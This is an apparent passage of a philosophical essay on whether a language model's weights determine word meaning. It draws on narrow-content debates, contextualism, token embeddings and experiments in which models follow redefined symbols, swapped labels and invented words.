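The thread was the best candidate for what "I" refers to in ordinary chat, and if we treat it as the agent here too, the two requests raise no new difficulty. Hattiangadi (2019), in *In Defence of Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a powerful challenge. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gives a similar reply, that the two halves of his brain are in effect two agents. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, also asks why we should count Mirror Man as one agent rather than conjoined twins, and whether his halves work together.

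The two conversations are much less plausibly one agent than the two halves of a brain are, because neither conversation can draw on the other's text, and either could end while the other continued.

The answer is less clear if the runs work together. Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant to check the limit on every ward. The harness starts two further runs with identical instructions and connects one to Alder's records and the other to Birch's. Both find the same sentence on the same template and send "The ward's limit is 4 mg" back to the pharmacist's conversation. If the assistant and its runs are one agent, this is another Mirror Man case. We could count each run as a separate agent, but if we keep dividing agents whenever two matching answers differ in truth, we are making truth relative to the individual answer.

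Jerzak also doubts that we can isolate Mirror Man's two thoughts. Stalnaker held that we can't usually pick out a belief without mentioning its content, because we attribute beliefs to explain what a whole person does. If so, the left half of Mirror Man's brain may contain nothing that is the thought that Kit is human. This reply doesn't apply to the hospital answers, since each is a string of tokens that we can identify without knowing what it means. It might apply to beliefs stored in the weights, if a model has any, because they could be spread across millions of numbers.

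Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, likewise prefers to assign contents to whole agents, but he thinks this makes things worse for defenders of narrow content, because without separate inner thoughts they can't make truth relative to such thoughts. If the agent is the weights, there is also a problem for the nurses, who need to know whether the answer at Birch was true. They couldn't work that out from a single content for everything the weights are doing.

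Another reply uses the difference between left and right. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have to treat a left glove and a right glove as exact duplicates, although neither fits the other hand. Jerzak imagines a glove in a Paris vault that defines which side is "left". If a thought's content depends only on the thinker's internal properties and orientation relative to that glove, it depends very little on the outside world. The two requests aren't mirror images, but the server may store them in separate rows of a table. Although the row doesn't affect the answer, "the ward of whoever sent the request in row 1" could single out Alder. A defender of narrow content could count the row number as internal, but would then have to say that the two computations aren't quite duplicates.

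Chalmers questions whether duplicates must share all their internal properties. A thinker's internal state could include the fact that it contains this particular thought, a thought no duplicate has. Bourget and Mendelovici develop a similar idea, on which Mirror Man might think of each figure as the person who caused "this experience", with a different experience in mind each time. Likewise, the two hospital answers might be about the ward that "this request" came from. Their contents would differ because the requests are separate events, even though the numbers are identical.

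This view allows exact duplicates to differ in content, so it gives up what most philosophers have meant by "narrow". Chalmers thinks the view is still "internalist enough to be interesting". Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suspect that it rules out too little to be of much theoretical use. Bourget and Mendelovici reply that it is a substantial claim if the contents have to be ones the thinker represents. For a model, one would then have to show that it represents a request as "this request", which takes more than showing that it answers correctly. The original case is also still debated. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of it and argues that none of them refutes the view that content is internal.

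F_w gives the right result for both hospitals however we count the agents, because each request has its own setting. This is close to making truth relative to the individual thought, and F_w avoids triviality only if it treats different expressions differently. It does, because the reference of "the ward" depends on which ward the nurse means, that of "today" depends on the date, and that of "zero" depends on neither. But these differences follow from rules of English, which would apply to the same sentences if a network with very different weights had produced them.

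## The argument that the weights contribute little determinate meaning

If the rules of English and the setting fix what "the ward" refers to, whichever network produced the sentence, one might doubt that the weights contribute much meaning at all. A few labelled film reviews in a prompt can also decide whether "blue" stands for praise or hostility. Perhaps training gives a network little more than an ability to pick up meanings from whatever it reads. In steps, the argument is:

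1. The content of a model's words and internal states varies almost without limit with the input text and the setting.
2. So the weights do not fix any content. They fix only a function from contexts to contents.
3. Whatever fixes only a function so dependent on context contributes little determinate meaning.
4. So the weights contribute little determinate meaning.

A meaning is determinate if there is a definite fact about what it is. Step 2 requires a much weaker claim than premise 1. If even one word's content changed with the prompt, the weights alone wouldn't fix that word's content. Anyone who accepts the definition of F_w also accepts step 2. The phrase "almost without limit" only matters in premise 3, where it is supposed to make the weights' contribution small. Testing premise 1 requires experiments, but we can test premise 3 with one English word.

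### "I" and "you"

The content of "I" comes almost entirely from context. If you find a note in the street that reads "I can't come", you can't tell who can't come from your knowledge of English alone. Yet the character of "I" is a definite rule, that the word refers to whoever says or writes it. So a function can depend on context about as much as possible and still be a fully determinate meaning, and premise 3 is false as it stands.

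The words "I" and "you" both depend heavily on context, and across all conversations they can refer to the same people. If Amira tells Ben "I owe you ten euros" and Ben says the same words back, each word refers once to Amira and once to Ben. But the words differ in meaning, and anyone who mixed them up would get the debt the wrong way round. The difference lies entirely in the rules of English for what each word refers to, which are in place before any conversation starts.

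Even critics of the idea that meanings relate words to things in the world don't treat indexicals as a serious problem for it. One such critic, Vogel, concedes in *Lexical Flexibility, Natural Language, and Ontology* that the idea can accommodate words whose meanings give no truth conditions without a context.

A defender of premise 3 could say that "determinate meaning" was meant to cover only content. That makes the premise true, but then the conclusion repeats step 2.

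Still, some rules contribute almost nothing. In algebra, "x" stands for whatever the writer has just said it stands for. This rule is definite, but "y" has the same one, and we could swap the two letters throughout a page without changing its meaning. If a network treated every word like "x", its weights would supply a way of reading definitions but nothing about "water" in particular. So it seems we should ask whether the rule differs from word to word, rather than how much the content varies.

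### Painted leaves

There is a better version of the argument. "I" marks one gap, and its meaning specifies what goes into the gap. In a network, the earlier text can alter the vector at every word, including words with no gap to fill. That suggests a replacement for premise 3:

3\*. If context can change the meaning of every word, whether or not the word requires it, then the weights contribute little determinate meaning.

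Philosophers have argued for decades about whether human language works like this. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, sets out the debate using a distinction from François Recanati. In *saturation*, context fills a gap that a word's own meaning marks, as with "I" or "that". In *modulation*, context changes a word's meaning although nothing in the word requires it. A word's *standing meaning* is what it carries into every use, before context acts on it.

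In Charles Travis's example, someone has painted a plant's brown leaves green. A photographer who wants a green background can truly say "The leaves are green". The same sentence about the same plant seems false if someone says it to a botanist who studies leaf pigments. No word in the sentence obviously needs context to complete its meaning. Contextualists think that nearly every sentence behaves this way. "The Netherlands is flat" is true if we are comparing countries, but not if we are looking for somewhere to play snooker.

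Jason Stanley replies that such sentences often contain gaps we don't hear. "Green" might have a silent slot for the relevant part or standard. In that case the leaves are an example of saturation after all, and 3\* adds nothing to the failed premise 3.

Minimalists, including Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, accept that people often communicate something modulated, but hold that the sentence also has a minimal content of its own. Cappelen and Lepore identify this content with what all uses of the sentence have in common, while Borg (in 2004) identified it with what the sentence would communicate without modulation. On either account, modulation leaves the standing meaning intact, so 3\* is false. However, it is hard to say whether the painted leaves are green in the minimal sense without siding with the photographer or the botanist. A minimalist can reply that whether the leaves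 meet the truth condition is a question about leaves, and that a theory of meaning only has to state the condition.

Contextualists give standing meaning a smaller role, but most of them keep it. Recanati treats it as one of several things that determine what a word contributes on an occasion. Radical contextualists add that standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of a content, so it always needs some processing first. Pietroski (2023), in *One Word, Many Concepts*, argues that the meanings of words like "book" and "window" don't determine a set of things the words apply to. "Book" can be used to talk about a text or a physical object, and no single set of things looks like its extension. Pietroski concludes that the meaning of "book" leaves room for several related concepts, not that the word has no meaning. A defender of 3\* therefore needs a more extreme view, on which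 words have no standing meanings.

### Words as cues

Recanati calls that view *meaning eliminativism*. Experiments on reading led the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman close to it. In *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (2009), he proposed eliminating the mental lexicon, the store in which most linguists think people keep an entry for each word.

He objected that the entries would have to contain too much. "Finished the book" means finished writing it if the subject is an author, reading it if the subject is a student, and eating it if the subject is a goat. In one experiment, the word "arresting" made people quicker to read out both "cop" and "crook", but "She arrested the…" helped only with "crook". To cover such effects, a verb's entry would need its senses, the grammar that goes with each sense, and the people, tools and places typically involved in the action. The lexicon would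 then duplicate much of what a person knows about the world.

Elman suggested that words are cues to meaning, much as bones are cues for a palaeontologist reconstructing a dinosaur. He illustrated this with a small network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running internal state. After "A butcher uses a saw to cut", its state predicts meat, but if the sentence begins with "A person" instead, it predicts a tree. Nothing in the network corresponds to a dictionary entry for "saw" or "cut".

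The philosopher Agustín Rayo (2011) reaches a similar view by different reasoning in *A Plea for Semantic Localism*. He defends a conception of language that does without linguistic meanings and uses it to address paradoxes about vagueness and truth. Grindrod reports that, on Rayo's account, a speaker associates each expression with a "grab-bag" of memories, images and bits of general knowledge, and draws from it whatever the occasion requires.

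3\* needs eliminativism, but eliminativism doesn't support the conclusion about weights. Elman says a word's effect depends on both the network's prior state and its weights, and that information removed from the lexicon still has to go somewhere. In his network it goes into the weights. The network expects meat after "butcher" because training set its weights that way, and different training would have produced other expectations. The same goes for Rayo's grab-bag, since whatever a model has in place of memories and general knowledge is in its weights, apart from what the prompt supplies. So even if a network has no standing word meanings, its weights could still determine most of how it handles "saw".

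### Grindrod's transformer theory

Elman's network was much simpler than a transformer, the attention-based network that current chatbots use. Grindrod concludes that a transformer would put into practice a new theory of meaning, between minimalism and radical contextualism.

Grindrod assumes that language models interpret sentences and that the interpretation consists in the context-dependent vectors. For readers who reject this, Grindrod offers a weaker assumption, that a transformer is only a scientific model of something that interprets sentences. Grindrod had argued in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that a model's output can be meaningful because it belongs to an existing public language, but that argument doesn't extend to the vectors, which aren't part of a public language.

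Attention changes the vector at practically every word, which supports the contextualist side. The word's starting vector doesn't have to contain a signal that it needs completing, and the architecture doesn't limit in advance which features of the text can affect the vector. Grindrod therefore classes the process as modulation and takes transformers to be contextualist.

But attention starts from token vectors, each token's fixed entry in the embedding table, and Grindrod treats a word's token vector as its standing meaning. This vector has the same length as the vectors the last layer outputs, so it doesn't seem to have the wrong format to figure in an interpretation, as radical contextualists claim standing meanings do. A transformer thus has the standing meanings that minimalists want, although the network almost always modifies them.

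To show that token vectors carry information about meaning, Grindrod lists the nearest neighbours of two words, with a similarity score for each:

| Neighbours of "horse" | Score | Neighbours of "rock" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| horses | 0.68 | rocks | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.43 | stone | 0.46 |
| cattle | 0.38 | metal | 0.38 |
| cow | 0.37 | pop | 0.37 |
| animal | 0.37 | rocky | 0.36 |
| animals | 0.36 | stones | 0.36 |
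| dogs | 0.36 | punk | 0.34 |
| bike | 0.35 | boulder | 0.34 |
| sheep | 0.35 | cliff | 0.34 |
| livestock | 0.35 | wood | 0.32 |

The list for "horse" contains animals and one other thing people ride. The list for "rock" mixes words from geology and music, and "metal" and "stones" could belong to either. Linguists usually separate words like "rock", which have unrelated meanings, from words like "book", whose senses are connected. In a transformer, each word of either kind has a single starting vector, which attention then modifies.

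Both lists come from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and it is tiny compared with today's chatbots, so the lists are weak evidence about their embedding tables. Grindrod also cites work on idioms, which found that an expression's context-dependent vector tends to be further from the token vector when people use the expression idiomatically than when they use it literally. We would expect this if the token vector were something like a literal meaning.

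I doubt—or rather, there is reason to doubt—

 that every change to a vector is a change of meaning. Grindrod's own example is "Birds fly", which gets different vectors on its own and after the sentence "London is the capital of England". Nobody would say that the remark about London changed what "Birds fly" means. As *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* points out, a token's vector soon stops representing that token's meaning alone, because it also collects information about the surrounding text. The fact that attention alters every vector is therefore not enough to establish premise 1.

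It also isn't clear that attention only modulates meaning. The same mechanism has to find a referent for "she" and adjust "green" to the conversation. The token vector for "she" could well contain a signal that makes later layers search for a person, which would be the network's version of a gap. Attention can change a vector without such a signal, but that doesn't show that no such signals exist.

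### Is a token vector a meaning?

Grindrod argues that if token vectors aren't meanings, the context-dependent vectors can't be either, because attention only turns vectors into other vectors. This doesn't follow, since the word "horse" has a meaning even though its individual letters don't. A token vector could likewise be just a label from which the network later computes a meaning.

In at least some models, a token's vector is more than a label. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) took all 50,265 token vectors from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and automatically sorted them into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. Many clusters contained only word fragments, symbols or a handful of tokens, but 67 had a fairly clear theme, such as body parts, smells, clothing or Halloween figures.

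They then compared the clusters with people's ratings of words. One cluster contained 340 words with ratings for pleasantness, among them "horrible" and "disgusting". About 79 per cent of these fell into the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words. Random samples of the same size had far lower percentages in those bands. In total, 73 clusters had an unusual distribution on at least one of five measures, most often on how concrete the words were. Some of the information is arguably about the world rather than meaning, since one cluster consists of politicians' names and another of American sports teams.

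Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models require a store of word meanings. Their results show that RoBERTa has one in its embedding table, but a later experiment suggests that models do not need one there. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the learned table with codes that training could not change. Each of the 49,152 tokens got a unique 16-digit binary number, repeated 128 times to fill a vector of 2,048 entries. Token 5's number, for example, was 101 followed by thirteen zeros. These codes identify tokens but contain no information about their meanings.

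Bochkov trained four models with variants of these codes and one with an ordinary table, on about 100 billion tokens each:

| Test | Fixed codes | Learned table |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the best of four continuations) | 51.4–53.3% | 57.8% |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 42.3–44.5% | 47.7% |

The learned table helps, but the models with fixed codes still score far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on HellaSwag. Any standing meanings those models have must be in their other weights. These models also kept a learned vector for each token at the output end, where the network computes its probabilities, so the experiment did not remove everything specific to a word. Bochkov had drawn a bolder conclusion in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), after smaller models with fixed vectors made from pictures of the characters beat ordinary ones on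 the MMLU test. But the scores in the main comparison were 22 and 11 per cent, both below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Many words don't have a token vector of their own. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which means unhappiness. In *From Tokens to Words*, Guy Kaplan and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which a model puts such words together. They took the vector at the last piece of a word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from the fifth to seventh layers of Llama 2 7B, the model repeated the whole word 64 per cent of the time. It failed to repeat about 23 per cent of the words whichever layer the vector came from.

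The researchers also found that, for 85 per cent of the words they examined, the feed-forward weights (the block that follows attention in each layer) added something corresponding to the whole word before the word appeared in the vector itself. They call this retrieval from an "inner lexicon". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar store that also covers names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg". A model's ability to repeat a word doesn't prove that it has retrieved the word's meaning. But if these stores do contain meanings, they are standing meanings that no token vector holds.

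Another proposal is that the token vector is a word's most typical meaning. *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024) connects this with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's idea of a prototype, the kind of example that comes to mind first. This could work for "horse", but it works badly for "rock", because nothing typical lies halfway between a stone and a genre of music.

A token vector is better described as an input to a meaning. On its own, it is a list of numbers that could play a different role in another network. The vector and the weights that act on it together determine how the network will treat the word in any text. This combination is a better candidate for the word's standing meaning, and it also stays the same between conversations. So 3\* is wrong to treat every alteration by context as something the weights fail to contribute, because the weights determine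 how the text supplied by the prompt affects each word.

### What "how much" could mean

The conclusion that the weights contribute "little" suggests that we could divide a meaning into a part from the weights and a part from the prompt. We could try to do this by counting information, but counting the bits that come from context doesn't measure what the rule for a word contributes. If eight people are in a room, three bits, or three yes-or-no answers, are enough to identify the one who said "I". Three bits are also enough to identify the person addressed, and without the rule for "I" we wouldn't know which of the two to look for.

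In 1974, the biologist Richard Lewontin discussed a similar problem about genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each.

Suppose we give two networks three prompts and record how often each network uses "blue" for praise. The numbers are invented.

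| | No examples | "Blue" marks praise | "Blue" marks hostility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Network B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Network A follows the examples and network B ignores them. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, divides up the variation in such a table. The squared distances of the six results from the overall average of 50 add up to 3,200. Differences between the prompts' averages account for half of this, 2 × (20² + 20²) = 1,600. Both networks average 50, so the difference between their averages accounts for none of it. The remaining half is *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the network.

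The weights' own share is zero by this method, even though replacing A with B under the second prompt lowers the result by 40 points and the weights determine whether the examples have any effect.

The shares also depend on which prompts we include. If we leave out the prompt in which "blue" marks hostility, the overall average becomes 60 and the squared distances add up to 1,200, with the networks, the prompts and the interaction accounting for 400 each. The weights' share has gone from zero to a third, although neither network has changed. Lewontin made the same criticism of attempts to measure the share due to genes, since the result holds only for the genes and environments in the sample.

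Some effects can be divided into shares among their causes. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) gives the example of a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Physics has a law for the force that each produces, so we can calculate the two forces separately and compare them. But genes and environment have no common unit, so we can't say whether changing a plant's breed is a bigger or smaller change than changing its fertiliser.

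Weights and prompts look more like the plant than the particle. Even if network B scored exactly ten points higher than network A with every prompt, so that weights and prompts did not interact, we would only know the effect of swapping A for B. We would have no general way to say whether that was a bigger change than swapping one prompt for another. We also can't measure either contribution by removing the other, because weights and text produce nothing without each other.

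We can still make comparisons that don't require shares, by changing the network while keeping the prompt the same, or changing the prompt while keeping the network the same. The weights would contribute little to a word's meaning if differently trained networks gave the word the same content under nearly every prompt. That may be true of English sentences, if their words inherit their reference from other people's use. But the weights would then contribute little because of the public language, not because prompts are powerful.

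### What experiments would have to show

No experiment on a network's internals could establish the part of premise 1 that concerns the setting. The runs at Alder and Birch were identical inside, and their answers differed in content because the nurses meant different wards. The part about input text is open to experiment. For it to hold, the results would have to show several things:

- Prompts can give new meanings to ordinary words with strong associations from training, as well as to arbitrary labels and invented words. Making "blue" stand for praise is easier than making "praise" stand for hostility.
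- The new meaning carries over to questions unlike the examples. If a prompt redefines "water" as money, the network should infer that someone with plenty of water is rich, and should stop inferring that they won't go thirsty.
- The prompt does more than select a sense that training had already provided, as a mention of guitars does for "rock".
- The internal vectors change in what they represent. It isn't enough for the numbers to change, as they do for "Birds fly", or for the network to keep the old meaning and translate its answer at the last step.
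- Any resistance from the old meaning disappears with more examples or clearer instructions. If some remains however long the prompt is, the variation has a limit, and the weights set it.

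## How far a prompt can change what words mean to a model

Suppose a prompt redefines π as 462 and then asks for π's first digit. If a model answers "4", the prompt has overridden one of the best-known numbers in its training text. But not every possible reason for that answer involves a change in what "π" means. Results like this may therefore give weaker support than they seem to for the claim that the content of a model's words varies almost without limit with the input text.

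### Three explanations of a changed answer

The simplest explanation is *reinterpretation*, in which "π" now stands for the number 462 and the model's beliefs about circles haven't changed. Another is *compliance*, in which "π" keeps its old meaning and the model gives the answer the instruction calls for. A third possible explanation is a *change of belief*, in which "π" still stands for the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, but the model now treats that ratio as 462.

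| Question after the redefinition | Reinterpretation | Compliance | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the first digit of π? | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A crate holds π oranges. Is that more than 100? | yes | depends on how far the model thinks the instruction reaches | yes |
| What is a circle's circumference divided by its diameter? | about 3.14 | about 3.14 | 462 |
| What is the Earth's surface area? | 510 million km² | 510 million km² | 75 billion km² |

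Asking for the first digit can't separate these explanations. Questions about circles that don't use the symbol can pick out a change of belief, because only a model that had changed its belief would give a new answer. (The figure of 75 billion assumes that the model works out the area with the usual formula, 4πr².)

Reinterpretation is hard to distinguish from compliance. If a prompt redefines a number word, a model that complies only when a question looks like part of the exercise may go back to the old meaning when it has to count oranges. Applying the new definition everywhere is different. When a contract defines "Products" as the items in an appendix, a lawyer who reads the word that way throughout isn't pretending, because the contract has given it that meaning. For words that people read, reinterpretation may just be following a definition consistently. The distinction matters more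 for a network's internal vectors, which could still represent the old number.

### Redefined symbols

The π question comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse when trained with more computing power. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 questions, each with one answer that fits the usual meaning and one that fits the new meaning. People who checked a sample of the questions always agreed with the intended answers.

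In every series of models, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. The smallest models all beat guessing, but more than half of the largest matched it or did worse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

In Python, the line "len, print = print, len" swaps two built-in functions, so that "print" measures length and "len" displays text. Python's rules determine what each name refers to after the swap, so nobody could read the line as a false claim about the functions. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found that models still preferred the usual code after such swaps, even though it was now wrong, and that larger models did worse.

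*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported early signs that this trend might not continue. With one worked example in the prompt, performance no longer declined steadily with model size on any of the prize tasks studied. It either stayed flat or fell and then recovered in the largest models.

Recent models do far better. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran the original 1,244 questions again:

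| Model | Answers that follow the new meaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0% |

GPT-6-astra therefore got only two or three questions wrong. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both GPT models gave the usual answer about 98 per cent of the time, so the redefinitions had changed the answers. These results don't show that size alone reversed the trend, because developers also train current models to follow instructions. Most of the models in the contest had learned only to continue text, and text in which π is 462 is rare.

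Before these results, the main follow-up study, *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show the old trend continuing. It gave 19 models new values for 15 constants and for various units of measurement. Some prompts set a constant to a given number, such as π to −10, and others set it to another constant, such as π to Planck's constant, a tiny number from physics. The questions ranged from naming a constant's first digit to solving problems with several steps. Stringli and colleagues called an answer *anchored* if it would have been correct without the redefinition.

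These are the numbers of anchored answers, out of 15, from three sizes of Meta's Llama model. The number after each name is how many billion parameters, or weights, the model has.

| Model | First digit, number assigned | Problem with several steps, constants swapped | Same problem, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 0 | 8 | 14 |

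A sensible reading of the instruction may partly explain why the largest model looks the most stuck in its old meanings on the hard problems. The problem for π was to find the Earth's surface area, which doesn't depend on what the symbol stands for, and the question doesn't contain "π". A model that had reinterpreted "π" perfectly would give the usual answer, and Stringli and colleagues would count it as anchored. Most of the other hard problems also leave out the constant's name and symbol. In questions that asked about the constant directly, the largest Llama almost never ignored a number assigned by the prompt. It sometimes ignored swaps between constants, giving anchored answers to 4 of the 15 first-digit questions, or 7 in multiple choice.

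This reading would also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave only slightly fewer anchored answers when it could reason at length first. If these answers had been careless slips, one might expect the model to catch more of them by reasoning.

Refusals also complicate the comparison between model sizes. Averaged over all the free-form questions about constants, more than half of Llama 8B's completely wrong answers were refusals to use the new value, compared with about 1 per cent for Llama 405B. A small model that refuses a question can't give an anchored answer to it, so the model may look more flexible than it is.

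Logic puzzles avoid the problem with the Earth, because the redefined symbol appears in the question. For *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 puzzles, seven of which redefined a logical operation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got six of the seven right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. In one puzzle, "AB", which normally means "A and B", meant "A or B". Under the new rule, the expression to be simplified is always true, but ChatGPT and Gemini used the standard rule and simplified it to B.

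Claude made a different mistake. A NAND gate is a circuit that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The prompt stated that it "outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1", and Claude rejected this and used the standard table. Claude should have followed the sentence if it was a definition, but was right to object if it was a claim about NAND gates, since that claim is false. The wording allows both readings, so a low score on such a question may mean that the model misjudged whether the writer was defining a term or describing one, not that it was unable to use the new meaning.

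### Swapped and meaningless labels

Examples can give a word a new meaning without stating a definition, as the "blue" and "green" labels did for film reviews. A harder test swaps labels that already have meanings, so that every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive".

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested swapped labels on several classification tasks, with 16 examples for each label. Answers were scored against the ordinary labels, so a model that adopted the swap would score well below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent with ordinary labels and 22.5 per cent with swapped ones, so it followed the swap in most cases. Small models changed much less, and models in the GPT-3 series fell to the level of guessing but not clearly below it. Greater size therefore helped models follow swapped labels,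 although in the same period it hurt their performance with redefined symbols.

Another experiment replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", and small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller models in OpenAI's Codex series scored close to chance, while the largest scored above 80 per cent.

Instruction training made it easier for a prompt to give a new label a meaning but harder to reverse the meaning of an old one. With swapped labels, Google's PaLM scored as low as 31 per cent, but Flan-PaLM, a version with extra training on instructions, never scored clearly below chance. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points for the smallest size. If meanings came only from the prompt, the extra training should have made both tasks easier or both harder.

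More examples don't seem to remove the difficulty models have with swapped labels, at least in older models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, even when given as many examples as each could take. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that getting a model to swap sentiment labels took many more examples than getting it to adopt a persona.

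A stronger claim comes from Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, who tested eight models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The prompts contained up to eight examples in total. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with eight examples:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, swapped labels | Answers that follow the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
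| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot redefine what labels mean in models of this size, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. If the true label is "positive" and the swapped one is "negative", no answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

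On film reviews, the model followed the swap about half the time, as expected from chance. Eight examples disrupted the old use of the labels without establishing a new one. The prompt also still told the model to classify each review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which favours the ordinary meanings and may partly explain why the model didn't follow the swap more often.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more favourable results even for models with just over a billion parameters, including some without attention. These models learned swapped labels from examples, and transformers improved most as the number of examples grew. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit for small models, though a model can improve with more examples without fully adopting the swap.

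None of these label experiments tested a frontier model from 2026. GPT-6-astra's score on Redefine suggests that a current model would do better with swapped labels. But Redefine states its new meanings outright, and a model might follow a stated rule more reliably than one it has to infer.

A change in labels is also weak evidence of a change in meaning. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave small models descriptions of cats and dogs labelled at random with the nonsense words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Since the labels followed no pattern, none of them could have come to mean "dog". Yet the four models tested learned to use these words as answers, giving the five together between 42 and 67 per cent of the probability for the next answer and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent.

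Liu also labelled all eight examples "cat" and then gave the model a description of a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters answered correctly at most 12 per cent of the time. Partway through Llama 3.2 1B, the vectors still favoured "dog" over "cat" almost every time, but later layers reversed this. The method for reading the vectors is imprecise, but the result fits compliance better than reinterpretation, because the network seems to have computed the ordinary answer and then replaced it to match the examples.

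Label accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, but follow-up questions could test them more directly. After a run of swapped reviews, we could ask whether the writer of a new review that praises the film would recommend it. The answer would still be yes if the model had only reinterpreted "negative", but it might be no if the model had changed its beliefs about the reviews. To separate reinterpretation from compliance, we could ask what "a negative remark about the acting" would be like. If the new meaning had carried over, the model would describe praise.

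### Invented words

An invented word has no usual meaning that it could keep while the model goes along with the prompt, so testing with one rules out this simplest form of compliance. However, the model might get the right answer from the surrounding words without having learned anything about the invented one.

*WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) adapts puzzles about pronouns to test whether a model can learn a new word from a definition in its prompt. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", we know from "big" that "it" is the trophy. If we replace "big" with an invented word, only someone who has learned the word from its definition can solve the puzzle.

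Other tests use invented words without defining them. In *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), each sentence contains two invented words and a connective that shows how they are related. For example, a reader of "I grow daxes, for instance wugs" can infer that wugs are a kind of dax. The researchers used two words so that a model couldn't succeed by picking the only new one. They also varied which word had which role, in case a model was biased towards the sound of one.

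Small models can do poorly at such inferences. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a single sentence about a food's effect on a patient, with a new word in place of the verb "revitalizes". The model defined the new word as "a type of food". A version with extra training on learning new words gave a much better definition. In another case, the original model wrote "a wug is a wug". "Wug" is a nonsense word from a famous experiment on children's grammar, so it probably occurs in the training text.

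Results are similar for real new words. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on recently coined Korean words. Showing a word in use raised scores by 13 points for institutional terms and by 20 to 21 points for words from two other areas. Context helped less with the institutional terms, many of which are strings of familiar nouns whose parts already reveal much of the meaning.

Wu and Xiao compared invented words with redefined ones in the same experiment. They made up the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on it. These are the error rates when the model did not see the definitions:

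| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 15% | 4% |

Both models did worst on common words with new meanings, although the invented words were rarer. A model learns a familiar word's meaning in training, and if it hasn't seen the new definition, nothing leads it to use a different one. DeepSeek's mistakes were also stable. When Wu and Xiao sampled ten more answers to each question it had got wrong, all ten repeated the same mistake for 41 per cent of the questions.

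A short definition based on the source largely solved the problem across all three kinds of term, reducing DeepSeek's error rate from 28.5 to 2.9 per cent and GPT-6-astra's from 18.2 to 1.8 per cent. On a larger set of questions, asking DeepSeek to write its own definition first raised its accuracy only from 70 to 71 per cent. The original definition raised it to 97 per cent, so the prompt was supplying something that the weights didn't contain.

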